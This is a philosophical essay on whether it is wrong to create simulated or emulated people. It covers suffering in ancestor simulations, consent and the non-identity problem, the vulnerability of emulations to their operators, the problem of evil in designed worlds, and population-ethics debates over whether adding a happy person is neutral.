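In a faithful replay, the operator has to include suffering on purpose. Grief and fear affect what people do next, so leaving them out changes everything that follows. A woman who lost a child at 30 may have moved to another town, changed her work and separated from her husband. If the operator saves the child, or lets the child die but spares her the grief, her later life will differ from the original woman's. Similarly, historians could not find out how a city endured a siege by simulating inhabitants who didn't mind being hungry.

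Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind an *ancestor-simulation*. Bostrom estimates that it would require between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, assuming 100 billion people who each live for 50 years. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run an ancestor-simulation in one second with less than a millionth of its power. In that second, the simulated people would live through a total of about five trillion years, including every famine and plague in history.

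Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true. Either almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to build computers that can run ancestor-simulations, or almost none of the survivors run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation ourselves. He suggests that survivors might refrain because they come to think it wrong to make the simulated people suffer. For this to keep simulations rare, nearly every surviving civilisation would have to reach this view and have the power to stop any members who disagreed. If just one in a million ran a billion ancestor-simulations, there would still be an average of a thousand for every surviving civilisation.

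Bostrom also doubts that a ban would be justified, remarking that "it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral" and that we tend to regard the existence of our race as a great good. That is true of humanity's existence, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should run human history a second time. Nobody planned the original Black Death, but an operator who replays the fourteenth century starts the program knowing that millions of people will die of plague. Parents take a risk that their child will suffer terribly, whereas the operator makes such suffering certain.

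Bostrom's paper raises two other possibilities that might reduce the suffering. Simulators could run only a few people in full and fill the rest of the world with "shadow-people", modelled in just enough detail to seem real. But Bostrom isn't sure that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. Simulators could also skip parts of a life and supply false memories of them. That might work for a toothache, but much of the suffering in a bereavement lies in remembering, so a false memory of a child's death would still hurt for years. The program might also have to compute what living through a terrible year would have been like to write a convincing memory of it, and that could come close to simulating the year.

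### Designing the suffering out

An operator who isn't trying to reproduce the past has much more freedom. The institute chooses the woman's world, so it can leave out cancer and war. Benatar has a second argument, separate from the asymmetry, that our lives are much worse than we notice, partly because, as Harman reports, we spend some of every day hungry, tired or thirsty. Harman doubts that these feelings are always bad, but the institute could reduce them too.

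It could also change what she is able to feel. Anders Sandberg, who works on the ethics of brain emulation, has suggested virtual painkillers. Painkilling drugs cause side effects because they also act on parts of the body unrelated to the pain. In an emulation, an operator could adjust only the relevant settings, or block the output of the pain system entirely. Sandberg warns that this depends on understanding what produces suffering, since an emulation could also suffer through an undiscovered mechanism. He also recommends assuming that an emulated system may have all the mental properties of the original, and treating it accordingly.

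The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a fuller strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. It has three steps.

1. *Access.* An operator may create an advanced digital mind only if a series of small replacements could turn it into a normally functioning human without changing how its parts work together. No replacement may involve more than a tenth of the system. Nobody has to carry out the series, but the laws of nature must allow it. Saad and Bradley argue that a conscious mind that passes this test has experiences similar to that human's, using the "dancing qualia" argument, which a later section examines.
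2. *Monitor.* The operator works out which internal states the mind is likely to enter, and checks for those that go with suffering in humans. The signs include what the mind reports, how it behaves, and whatever patterns of brain activity neuroscience has linked to suffering.
3. *Prevent.* The operator keeps the mind out of those states, either by shielding it from harmful events or by changing how it processes them.

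Emulations are the natural candidates to pass the access test, because they copy the organisation of a human brain. Most other designs would fail it, and Saad and Bradley consider this a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of building digital minds.

The strategy has practical limits. An operator can't simply remove the brain's pain centre, because the result would no longer match any normally functioning human and nobody could be confident about what it felt. Sandberg's most powerful painkiller might fail the test for the same reason. Engineers also can't check a new mind by building the intermediate stages, because those would be advanced minds too, and the strategy forbids building an advanced mind until it has passed the test. They would need to establish the match by theory alone, which Saad and Bradley call a formidable technical problem.

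In the grant case, the test would also exclude the woman's first years, because Saad and Bradley define a normally functioning human as a rational adult and she begins life as an infant. At that age, she couldn't tell anyone that something was wrong. The institute could avoid this by emulating an adult instead, but that person would have memories of a biological life, including all its griefs.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would change the kind of life she has. When a friend died, she would start to enter states associated with suffering, and the operator would have to step in. Saad and Bradley consider a looser rule that would allow some suffering if her life is worthwhile and the suffering benefits her in some way and also does some good beyond her. They fear that allowing a little could gradually lead to allowing a great deal. An institute with a grant to study how a painful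 illness develops would face that pressure from the start, because her suffering is part of what it is paying to observe.

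## The view that it wrongs the person who is made

A hospital that wants to study a painful illness has to ask its patients first. The institute in the grant case cannot ask the woman whether she wants to take part, or even to exist, because she doesn't exist until the program runs. Some philosophers think this gives her a complaint against the institute even if her life is happy. The natural reply is that parents don't ask their children either, and hardly anyone thinks that being born wrongs a child. That reply answers some complaints much better than others, because operators have powers that parents lack.

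### Consent to existence

The best-known argument about consent comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. A set of teaching notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, explains it with two cases. In the first, a rescuer breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him from the water. The rescuer owes him no compensation, because breaking the arm was part of saving him from something worse. In the second, a man called Wealthy can give his money away only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who keeps the gold. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy owes Unlucky damages, even if Unlucky is better off overall. She argues that we may generally harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not to give them an extra benefit.

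Creating a person looks more like dropping gold on someone than like rescuing them. A woman who never exists suffers no harm, so creating her doesn't save her from anything. It gives her many good things, along with illness, grief and eventually death, and she agreed to none of it. Shiffrin accepts that this applies to every parent, however careful. She thinks it helps explain why the law can make parents support their children.

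Several objections appear in the notes. One is that Wealthy could have killed someone, so part of what he did wrong was to take that risk. Another is that a rescuer can assume a drowning man would agree to a broken arm, whereas Wealthy can't be so sure about Unlucky. Shiffrin replies that the cases would still differ if consent were equally likely in both. If nine people in ten would accept a broken arm in return for a gold brick, and nine in ten would accept a broken arm to escape drowning, she would still say that only Wealthy owes damages.

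Another possibility is that harms and benefits belong on one scale, with harms counting for more than benefits of the same size. A large enough benefit could then justify a harm that nobody agreed to. The gold brick example doesn't rule this out, because a gold brick is a tiny benefit compared with a whole happy life. Shiffrin's argument shows that creating happy people is wrong only if a stronger claim is true, that even an enormous benefit cannot justify the harms that come with it. Many people are more confident that ordinary parents do no wrong than they are of this claim.

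But an institute that includes an illness it could have left out has a weaker defense than ordinary parents, because it can't argue that giving the woman a life required giving her the illness.

### The non-identity problem

The institute didn't leave the woman worse off by starting her life, because she would otherwise not have existed. This is an instance of the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to the ideas that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that almost any change in when or how people conceive a child produces a different child.

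Parfit's example is a community that uses up its natural resources. For two centuries people live slightly better than they otherwise would have, and after that much worse. But the policy also affects who has children with whom, and when, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was bad for none of them, yet it seems plainly wrong.

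Operators can appeal to the problem less often than parents can. Egg and sperm cells don't live long, so a couple who wait ten years until they can afford a child will have a different child. But a computer file lasts, so the institute could have stored the woman's starting state, spent ten years raising money for all 80 years of her life, and then run the same program. If her identity depends on that starting state, the same woman would have lived, and waiting would have been better for her. (Couples with frozen embryos have a similar option.) The problem also doesn't arise for most of what the institute does once she exists. Giving her a disease at 25, for example, would make an existing person worse off.

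The problem does arise when the flaw is in the starting state itself. Suppose the institute's only program would produce a woman who is always in moderate pain but whose life is still worth living. Shiffrin answers that harm doesn't require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On her account, pain and disability are harms because they create a gulf between what a person wants and her circumstances. *Wrongful Life* (2004) argues that it is wrong to deliberately create someone whose quality of life we can expect to be very poor, even if the life is worth living on balance and the parents could not have a better-off child instead.

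John Stuart Mill held a similar view, calling it "a crime against that being" to create someone who lacks "the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" (discussed in Magnusson 2018). In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) think being born can rarely count as a harm in the strict sense. They appeal instead to a principle of parental responsibility, which people can violate by having children in extremely bad conditions.

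These standards permit many simulated lives. An institute with a pleasant world and secure funding for 80 years would give the woman at least ordinary chances. It is much harder to say this of an institute whose grant might end 30 years into her life. Parents can run out of money too, but their child stays alive and someone else can take her in.

### A life at someone else's mercy

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that this dependence raises a moral problem even if the operator can prevent needless suffering. Chomanski adapts a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one person is extremely vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from the other person, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a person is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs,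 if she needs it less, or if the supplier has less discretion.

The woman in the grant case is about as vulnerable as anyone could be, because she needs computing power to exist, only the institute provides it, and the institute can stop at any time. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, points out that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an emulation's mind, or copy it without the emulation finding out. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza add that whoever runs a simulated world could adjust a person's psychology directly, cause disasters, or undo the past by returning to a save point.

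A simulated person could have an adult's mind but depend on others for her survival, as a small child does, for her entire life, without having chosen either. Small children grow out of that dependence, and adults who make themselves vulnerable to friends, lovers and airline pilots usually choose to.

Chomanski thinks creating an emulation can be permissible. He imagines a genie who offers a man, Balthasar, the chance to turn a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change the child's mood, intelligence or personality by remote control, or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but wrong in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. The real world is somewhere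 between the two, so whether it is permissible for operators to create emulations depends largely on how well institutions can stop them from abusing their power.

The first verdict is open to dispute. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree whenever they live under someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person treats them well. A mother who kept such a device in her adult son's body would seem to wrong him, even if she never intended to use it. On this view, the institute must give up some of its power as well as behave well.

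Most of the institutions that might protect emulations would rely on people who are no better than the operators. Chomanski considers several:

| Protection | How it would work | Chomanski's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Officials vet people before they may create emulations | Interest groups could gain control of the licensing body |
| Monitoring and punishment | Inspectors look for abuse, as child protection services do | Several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing |
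| Ethics boards | A board reviews each research project | There is little solid evidence that such boards protect research subjects |
| Ownership and encryption | Emulations own or legally control their hardware, and technology keeps intruders out | Imperfect officials would still have to enforce the law |
| Democratic control | Citizens challenge policies that fail emulations | Voters may know and care too little |

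Chomanski is more hopeful about competition. Emulations who could earn money would pay agencies to protect them and could switch agencies if the service was poor. They might also choose their citizenship, and states would then compete for their taxes by treating them well. Chomanski admits that states might instead compete for research business by weakening their definition of abuse, and doesn't know how to prevent that.

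This would do little for the woman in the grant case, who can't hire an agency because she doesn't know she needs one. She also has no income outside her world, and somebody would have to force the institute to let her move to another computer. Another proposal, which Chomanski makes for animal emulations, might help her more. It would let outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse.

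### The problem of evil in a designed world

An operator who controls everything in a person's world is responsible for what goes wrong in it. In *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, Shea (2017) compares such operators with God. Philosophers of religion have long asked how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering, and Shea tests whether the usual answers would excuse a human creator.

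The creator Shea has in mind is someone who wants to live in a virtual world. Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked, and most people say they would refuse to enter it. Shea thinks it would be more attractive if the virtual world contained inhabitants with minds and interests of their own, because the user could then make a real difference to someone. However, the user can only make a difference to people who need something. That leads to an argument in four steps:

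1. Any virtual world that is worth creating from the user's point of view will contain significant evil for its inhabitants, such as suffering and frustrated desires.
2. It is wrong to create a world with significant evil if one has the power and knowledge to create one with less.
3. The user has that power and knowledge.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that is worth creating from the user's point of view.

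The first defence is free will. In the religious version, God allows people to do evil because freedom is valuable. Some critics answer that God could have created only people who would always freely choose well. That answer doesn't work against human creators, who couldn't predict every choice in advance. They would also struggle to build a program that stepped in before every harmful act, and if they succeeded, nobody in the simulation could do anything that mattered. Shea therefore accepts that a world of independent people will contain some evil. But a user who builds a world full of war can't blame only the soldiers, because the user could have given them a more peaceful society or less violent tempers. Free will also doesn't explain earthquakes, or the suffering of infants and animals.

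The defence from natural laws, which Shea takes from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, covers more of this suffering. People can make plans and learn from experience only if their world behaves regularly, and regular laws will sometimes hurt them. A fire that cooks food will also burn a hand. In a virtual world, the laws must be simple enough for a finite computer to run, which makes it hard to add secret exceptions whenever someone is in danger. But the creator also chooses the world's starting conditions, and the same laws would cause much less suffering in a world without dangerous germs and predators.

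A creator could also try to compensate people whose lives go badly, as God might by giving them an afterlife that makes up for everything. Shea doubts that human creators could do this. An afterlife of endless pleasure would be the experience machine again, and a richer world would need more inhabitants, whose own suffering would have to be made up for in yet more worlds. That last point seems hasty, since the richer world wouldn't have to meet a user's need to be useful and so might contain very little suffering. Cost is a more serious obstacle, because an institute that can't pay for the woman's remaining 50 years can't pay for an afterlife either.

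Shea concludes that the traditional defences help identify necessary conditions for creating a world, but not sufficient ones. The inhabitants must be able to run their own lives, so it would be wrong to include a law of nature that forced them to obey the user's spoken orders. Their world must also have regular laws they can discover. A world could meet these conditions and still contain far more suffering than anyone could justify.

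How far this argument applies to the institute depends on its aims. If it wants to give someone a good life, it can reject the first step, because it doesn't need her to suffer. If it wants to study illness, the first step is true of its project, although Shea leaves open whether research that benefits others could justify more suffering than a user's search for meaning could. The non-identity problem also complicates the second step, since a gentler world might contain entirely different people. Creating the harsher world may still be wrong even if it leaves nobody in it worse off.

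Unlike the institute, ordinary parents have a good answer to the third step, because they didn't design the world and can't replace it with a better one.

### People made for a purpose

Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) describes civilisations that simulate the likely results of every major decision before making it. Equations are usually enough. But answering some questions about how a society will behave requires modelling its members one by one, in such detail that the simulated people hope, love and suffer like the real ones. The *Simming Problem* is the question of how true to life such a simulation should be allowed to be.

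Banks's civilisations disagree about this. A few create whole populations and delete them as soon as they have their results. Others think this is acceptable if the end comes instantly and without warning, since the simulated people existed only to serve a purpose and have now served it. Most either avoid creating such people or plan from the start to keep them running indefinitely. The appeal to purpose is weak, though whether a painless end harms anyone is a separate question. A couple might have a child to provide an heir or a worker for the farm. If they then love her and let her choose her own life, few people would say that they wronged her, and if she refuses to work on the farm, they would have no right to get rid of her.

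The comparison with parents therefore suggests that a selfish motive does not by itself make creation wrong. The maker's willingness to put the child's interests first when they conflict with that motive matters more. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, identify several ways making an emulation would differ from having a child. The maker may be a company that wants the emulation for its usefulness, may foresee particular harms to it, and may discard earlier versions while developing it.

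They illustrate this with Emma, an emulation that a company creates in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of all those brains. Engineers adjust her by trial and error until, after the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles someone dreaming or in psychosis. She needs about another million years' worth before she can think clearly. If some of the earlier versions were conscious, the company put them through confusion and perhaps terror to produce a useful later mind. Ordinary parents don't produce a series of damaged children and keep only the healthy one. Koene (2025) also lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of brain emulation.

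### Keeping her in the dark

The woman in the grant case has never heard of the institute. Telling her could ruin the study, because she might live very differently if she knew researchers were watching. In the story of Emma, the company tests her by secretly placing her in virtual situations. Bradley and Saad count systematic deception among the wrongs that such an emulation may suffer.

Shea considers two reasons for keeping the inhabitants of a virtual world ignorant. They might treat the user as a god to be feared or praised, which would make it impossible for the user to meet them as an equal. They might also find the truth very disturbing, since it could make their science, politics and religion seem trivial. Shea thinks that neither reason justifies deceiving people about the basic nature of their world, just as authorities must not suppress scientific results because they are inconvenient.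 Creators don't have to tell every inhabitant immediately, regardless of age or state of mind, but they must give people some way to discover the truth.

Shea also draws a comparison with parents, who may wait to tell a young child something difficult about her genetic history but shouldn't systematically deceive her about it once she is a competent adult. But parents who lie about a child's origins can't stop her from taking a DNA test or asking an aunt, whereas an operator can control all the evidence the woman will ever see. Her ignorance also makes the other complaints more serious, because she can't ask for legal protection, object to the research or ask what will happen when the grant ends. The institute has taken these decisions away from her even if she would have been just as happy not knowing. Whether deception makes a life go worse is a separate question.

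Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers for an hour and explain the experiment afterwards. An institute that followed this practice would have to tell the woman early enough in her life for her to act on what she learned.

### The person whose life is copied

An emulation involves a second person, the donor whose brain the operator copies. The donor can consent to things that affect her, such as the scan and the use of her private memories. An operator who copies her without permission wrongs her even if the copy is happy, because someone else now has access to everything she remembers. If she agrees to one emulation for a study of memory, she has not agreed to a thousand, or to their sale to another company.

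It is less clear whether the donor's agreement can bind the emulation. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, the donor could arrange protection for her emulated life before the procedure. If the emulation is a new person, the donor can at most decide for her as a parent decides for a child, and parents may not volunteer a child for painful research just because the parents find it interesting. Emma began as an average of thousands of people, so no donor could agree on her behalf.

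The emulation would remember signing the consent form, and might feel bound by it or cheated. But even if she is the same person as the donor, her earlier signature shouldn't settle the matter. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw whenever they like, so an emulation who asks the researchers to stop is using a right the donor would have had. An operator with a saved copy could get around her refusal by deleting her and reloading a version saved before she refused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, along with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded.

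Neither measure would help an emulation that can't object. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. The donor's instructions would then be the best available guide, much as doctors may follow a patient's earlier wishes when she can no longer speak. Operators should therefore ask donors beforehand what to do with a damaged emulation.

Simulation could also make consent easier to obtain. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that simulated trials could reduce participants' suffering or allow them to consent where ordinary trials could not. For example, a patient with advanced dementia may be unable to understand an experimental treatment, but an emulation made from a brain scan taken before she became ill could understand it and agree or refuse to take part in a simulated trial. That agreement would cover the trial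 but not the emulation's creation, since nobody could have asked the emulation about that beforehand.

Saad also proposes running some experiments on simulated subjects that aren't conscious, which would require nobody's consent. If such experiments could answer the institute's questions, it would have no scientific reason to create the woman.

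## The view that creating a happy simulated person is neutral

Suppose the institute can get all its answers without a conscious subject. It still has the grant, and simulating the woman's life would neither help nor harm anyone else. The only reason left for starting the program is that she would have a happy life. Some philosophers think this is no reason at all. They accept that a happy life is good for the person living it, but they think adding one more happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

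### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argues that having a happy child does not increase the child's happiness, because the child was not less happy before birth. The parents may be delighted, but Narveson treats that as a side effect. Narveson concludes that the child's future happiness gives the parents no moral reason to have the child, and regards wanting a bigger family or preferring a universe with more people in it as a matter of taste. In 1973 Narveson summarised this view by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

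Narveson illustrates the point with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join. The average does rise, but no existing Fervian is any happier, and the king's subjects could fairly feel cheated. The example is a good objection to aiming for a higher average, but a weaker one to the total view, because the Martians were already happy before they joined Fervia, whereas the woman's happiness would be new.

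The usual foundation for neutrality is the *person-affecting view*, that an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, contrasts this kind of principle with an impersonal one, such as "We ought to increase happiness", under which it doesn't matter whether anyone gains. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, explain how neutrality follows. In the grant case, the argument goes like this:

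1. One outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone.
2. An outcome can be better or worse for a person only if she exists in both outcomes.
3. The woman exists only if the institute runs the program.
4. So if nobody else is affected, running the program is neither better nor worse than leaving the computer off.

A critic can object that if a simulated person is glad to be alive, existing seems better for her than never existing. Narveson would answer that the two can't be compared, because someone who never exists has no level of happiness, not even zero.

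The argument also leads to a conclusion that almost nobody believes. Suppose the program would give the woman a life of agony. She would still exist in only one of the outcomes, so by the same steps, running the program would be neither better nor worse than leaving the computer off.

### The procreation asymmetry

Most people who like Narveson's slogan believe the *procreation asymmetry*, the judgment that we must not create miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. Benatar also relies on this judgment, but most of its defenders want to conclude only that creating a happy person is neutral.

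Each half is plausible, but the two are hard to justify together. If the woman's future misery counts against creating her, even though she would otherwise never exist, why doesn't her future happiness count in favour? Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's verdict that the prospects of finding a compelling defence "are not promising". Chappell thinks the asymmetry is false.

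One defence of this view counts only people who actually exist. If the institute creates a miserable woman, it has treated a real person badly, but if it declines to create a happy woman, no real person has missed out. However, *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) shows that theories of this kind can require people to make great sacrifices to create happy children. The paper's example involves a woman with a genetic disease, but it works equally well with an operator who has three options.

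| Option | Operator's welfare | Simulated person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Run nothing | 10 | Never exists |
| Run a cheap, flawed program | 12 | −1 |
| Pay for a good program | 2 | 10 |

Running nothing is wrong because the operator is then the only actual person and would have been better off running the flawed program. Running the flawed program is also wrong, because the simulated person then exists and the good program would have produced more welfare for the two of them. The only permissible choice is to run the good program, giving up 8 units of welfare to create a happy person, but the asymmetry rules out such a duty.

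Narveson has a different defence, based on how people break duties. We have a duty to prevent misery, and an operator who runs a life of agony breaks it, because someone is now miserable and the operator could have prevented it. Even if we also had a duty to make people happy, an operator who leaves the computer off would not break it, because nobody is less happy than they could have been.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people welfare depend on their existing, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat welfare as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. Frick (2014) compares this with promising. If I make a promise, I have a reason to keep it, and if I know I can't keep it, I have a reason not to make it. But the fact that I would keep a promise gives me no reason to make one. Similarly, an operator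 who can't give a simulated person a decent life has a reason not to start the simulation, but being able to give them one is no reason to start it. An institute that starts a simulation with uncertain funding is like someone who makes a promise without knowing whether they can keep it.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's defence more plausible than earlier accounts, though they also criticise it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when explaining what is wrong with promoting welfare. I can see how the asymmetry would be true if happiness worked like promise-keeping, but someone who thinks more happiness is better will ask why it should work that way.

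The philosopher Melinda Roberts explains the difference by distinguishing between people's losses. On her view, variabilism, everyone matters morally, including people who never exist, but not all of their losses do. Roberts writes in *Scholarship* that a loss has no moral significance if the person incurs it by never existing, and full significance if she incurs it in a world where she exists. If the institute never runs a happy life, the woman's loss of that happiness doesn't count, because she never exists. If it runs a life of agony, she exists and suffers the loss, so it counts fully. This gives the right answers, but the rule about where a loss occurs is very close to the asymmetry it is meant to explain. It also assumes that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, which Narveson denies.

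### Broome's three outcomes

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds neutrality very attractive but argues that we have to give it up, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. The intuition covers a wide range of lives. Most people who are neutral about adding a person with a good life are also neutral about adding one whose life is somewhat better or worse. Broome's objection, applied to the grant case, needs only three outcomes:

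- **A:** The woman never exists.
- **B:** She lives for 80 good years.
- **C:** She lives for 30 good years.

Suppose nobody else is affected, and "neutral" means "equally good". Then A and B are equally good, and so are A and C, so B and C must be equally good too. But B is better than C, because the same people exist in both and the woman has 50 more good years in B. Neutrality in this sense therefore leads to a contradiction.

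A defender can reply that two options may not be equally good even if neither is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and leaving to fight for France. Neither choice seems better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but in the student's case it wouldn't. If adding the woman is neutral in this sense, B and C can both be neither better nor worse than A, even though B is better than C.

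Broome thinks this repair leads to a worse problem. Suppose the institute's money could also pay for the medical treatment of an existing patient.

| Outcome | Existing patient | Simulated woman |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Lives 80 years | Never exists |
| Short program | Lives 80 years | Lives 30 good years |
| Long program | Lives 60 years | Lives 80 good years |

The long program is better than the short one, since the woman gains 50 years, the patient loses only 20, and the shorter of the two lives is now twice as long. The short program is no worse than no program, because it only adds a happy person, so the long program is also no worse than no program. Yet under the long program the patient dies 20 years early, and the only gain is a life whose addition was meant to be neutral. Something bad combined with something neutral should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality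 "greedy", because it cancels out the harm to the patient.

The problem grows with the number of people added. Broome notes that global warming will kill a great many people and also change how many are born, so greedy neutrality might stop us from calling global warming bad. Similarly, if a company ran millions of happy simulated lives with resources that living people needed, a defender of neutrality might be unable to say that the company had made the world worse.

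Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is acceptable. He holds that adding a person is neither better nor worse because people may reasonably prefer either outcome. Someone who reasonably prefers a world with the woman in it might also think her life worth some loss to others. This makes greediness less mysterious, but it gives up much of neutrality's appeal, which was that we could ignore the people we might add.

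Broome suggests that neutrality may still be true as a claim about duty. The institute could then admit that simulating the woman's happy life would improve the world without having a duty to do so.

### What people think about adding a happy person

Broome calls neutrality our most common intuition. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share it. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people who were neither happy nor unhappy. The participants then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, who was either as happy or as unhappy as possible. The scale ran from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning "equally good".

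A second study asked 369 people about adding to either an empty world or one with ten billion neutral inhabitants. Each participant rated only a happy addition or only an unhappy one, so nobody could deliberately make the two answers match.

| World before the addition | Average rating, happy person added | Average rating, unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
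| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Participants thought adding a happy person made the world better, by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. If they had been neutral about happy additions, the middle column would be close to 4. The equal effects surprised Caviola and colleagues, who had expected unhappiness to count for more. In their other studies, participants had wanted clearly more happy people than unhappy ones before they would call a whole population good. Even when the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, participants said on average that about 62 percent of people had to be happy.

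These results are evidence against the claim that neutrality about outcomes is common sense. They aren't evidence against neutrality about duty, because participants rated worlds and did not say what anyone must do. People were much more cautious in a pilot study about acting. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, they wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

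An earlier experiment by the economist Dean Spears addressed the question of reasons more directly. Participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent thought both a happy life and a life of suffering would be relevant to the decision, and only 15 percent thought suffering alone was relevant. *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022) argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. One difficulty is that people who picture a happy child may also picture happy parents.

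Nobody seems to have repeated the studies by Caviola and colleagues. A search found no follow-up work, according to Reinstein's summary of two expert reviews for The Unjournal, which evaluates published research. One reviewer was only weakly confident in the main result, because people's answers might change if they saw more options or had more time to reflect. The other objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not match the view that any person holds.

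In a related experiment, reported in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) gave 115 British adults a budget to divide between two groups, one of which would exist only if the participant chose to create it. They estimated that 63.3 percent of participants were trying to maximise total welfare and 21.5 percent average welfare. Just over half would add people only if their health could reach some minimum level. But zero on the health scale meant the worst health imaginable, so some of these participants may just have been refusing to create people with terrible lives.

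### When a small risk of misery decides the matter

No operator could be certain that a simulated life would go well. Suppose the woman has a 90 percent chance of a happy life, worth 80 units of welfare, and a 10 percent chance of a miserable one, worth −80. On the total view, the expected value of running the program is 72 − 8 = 64, so the institute has a strong reason to go ahead. If happiness gives no reason to create anyone, only the −8 counts. Reducing the risk of misery to one in a million would bring the total close to zero, but it would still be negative.

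So someone who considers creating happy people neutral ends up opposing the creation of anyone whose happiness isn't guaranteed. The same reasoning applies to having children. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers have taken the asymmetry to favour human extinction, though others, including Frick, dispute this.

On Pummer's view, happiness can help to make creating someone permissible without making it a duty. The 10 percent chance of misery still counts against running the program, but the 90 percent chance of happiness could justify taking that risk. This is a good answer to the problem of risk, but accepting it means giving up Narveson's claim that a child's future happiness is morally irrelevant.

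It may also matter who bears the risk. If the same woman could turn out happy or miserable depending on events in her world, and she turns out miserable, the institute can tell her that she had a good chance of happiness. But if the risk is that the institute loads a faulty starting state, the miserable person might be someone who never had any chance of a happy life. It is much harder to justify her suffering to her by pointing to the happy woman who might have existed instead.

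### Once the program is running

Neutrality about creating the woman does not justify the institute in being neutral about her once she exists. Making her happy is then a case of making people happy, and her welfare counts in full. Narveson says that we have no duty to create new duties, but that we must fulfil the duties we have once they arise. Broome says that being neutral about "subtracting" a person means being neutral about never creating her, not about removing someone who already exists, which is killing.

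Roberts draws the same line for abortion. If an early abortion prevents a person from ever existing, that person's loss has no moral significance, whereas a late abortion ordinarily causes a loss to someone who already exists. On this view, deleting the woman's starting file before anyone has run it would be like the early abortion, and deleting her at 30 would deprive an existing person of her future.

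The exact moment at which neutrality ends is less obvious than the moment at which someone presses the start button. *A portable defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017) treats creation as a process that takes time. That fits a woman who begins as a simulated infant and whose mind develops gradually. An emulation of an adult would have memories, attachments and plans almost at once, so its operator would have no such period of uncertainty. (A later section considers the claim that running a program creates nothing new, which would make the start much less important.)

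If an operator copies a running mind, it is unclear whether the copy is an existing person, whose welfare counts in full, or a new one, whose creation this view treats as neutral. Thornley argues that cases in which one person splits into several raise problems for person-affecting views that are about as troubling as those the views were meant to avoid.

Suppose that after 30 years the institute finds enough money for another 50 years of computing. It could continue the woman's life, or delete her and give a new woman 50 equally good years. On the total view, applied simply, the two choices are equally good. A defender of neutrality, who distinguishes continuing a life from creating one, would keep the first woman alive because she would lose 50 good years if deleted, while the second woman does not yet exist.

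## Whether a simulated person is conscious and counts morally

Almost every reason for or against creating a simulated person depends on whether a computer running the right program has experiences. For example, deleting one simulated woman to make room for another deprives her of 50 good years only if she has experiences.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known argument that a simulated person would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A system's functional organization is its pattern of cause and effect, regardless of what its parts are made of. It includes how many parts the system has, which states each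 part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside.

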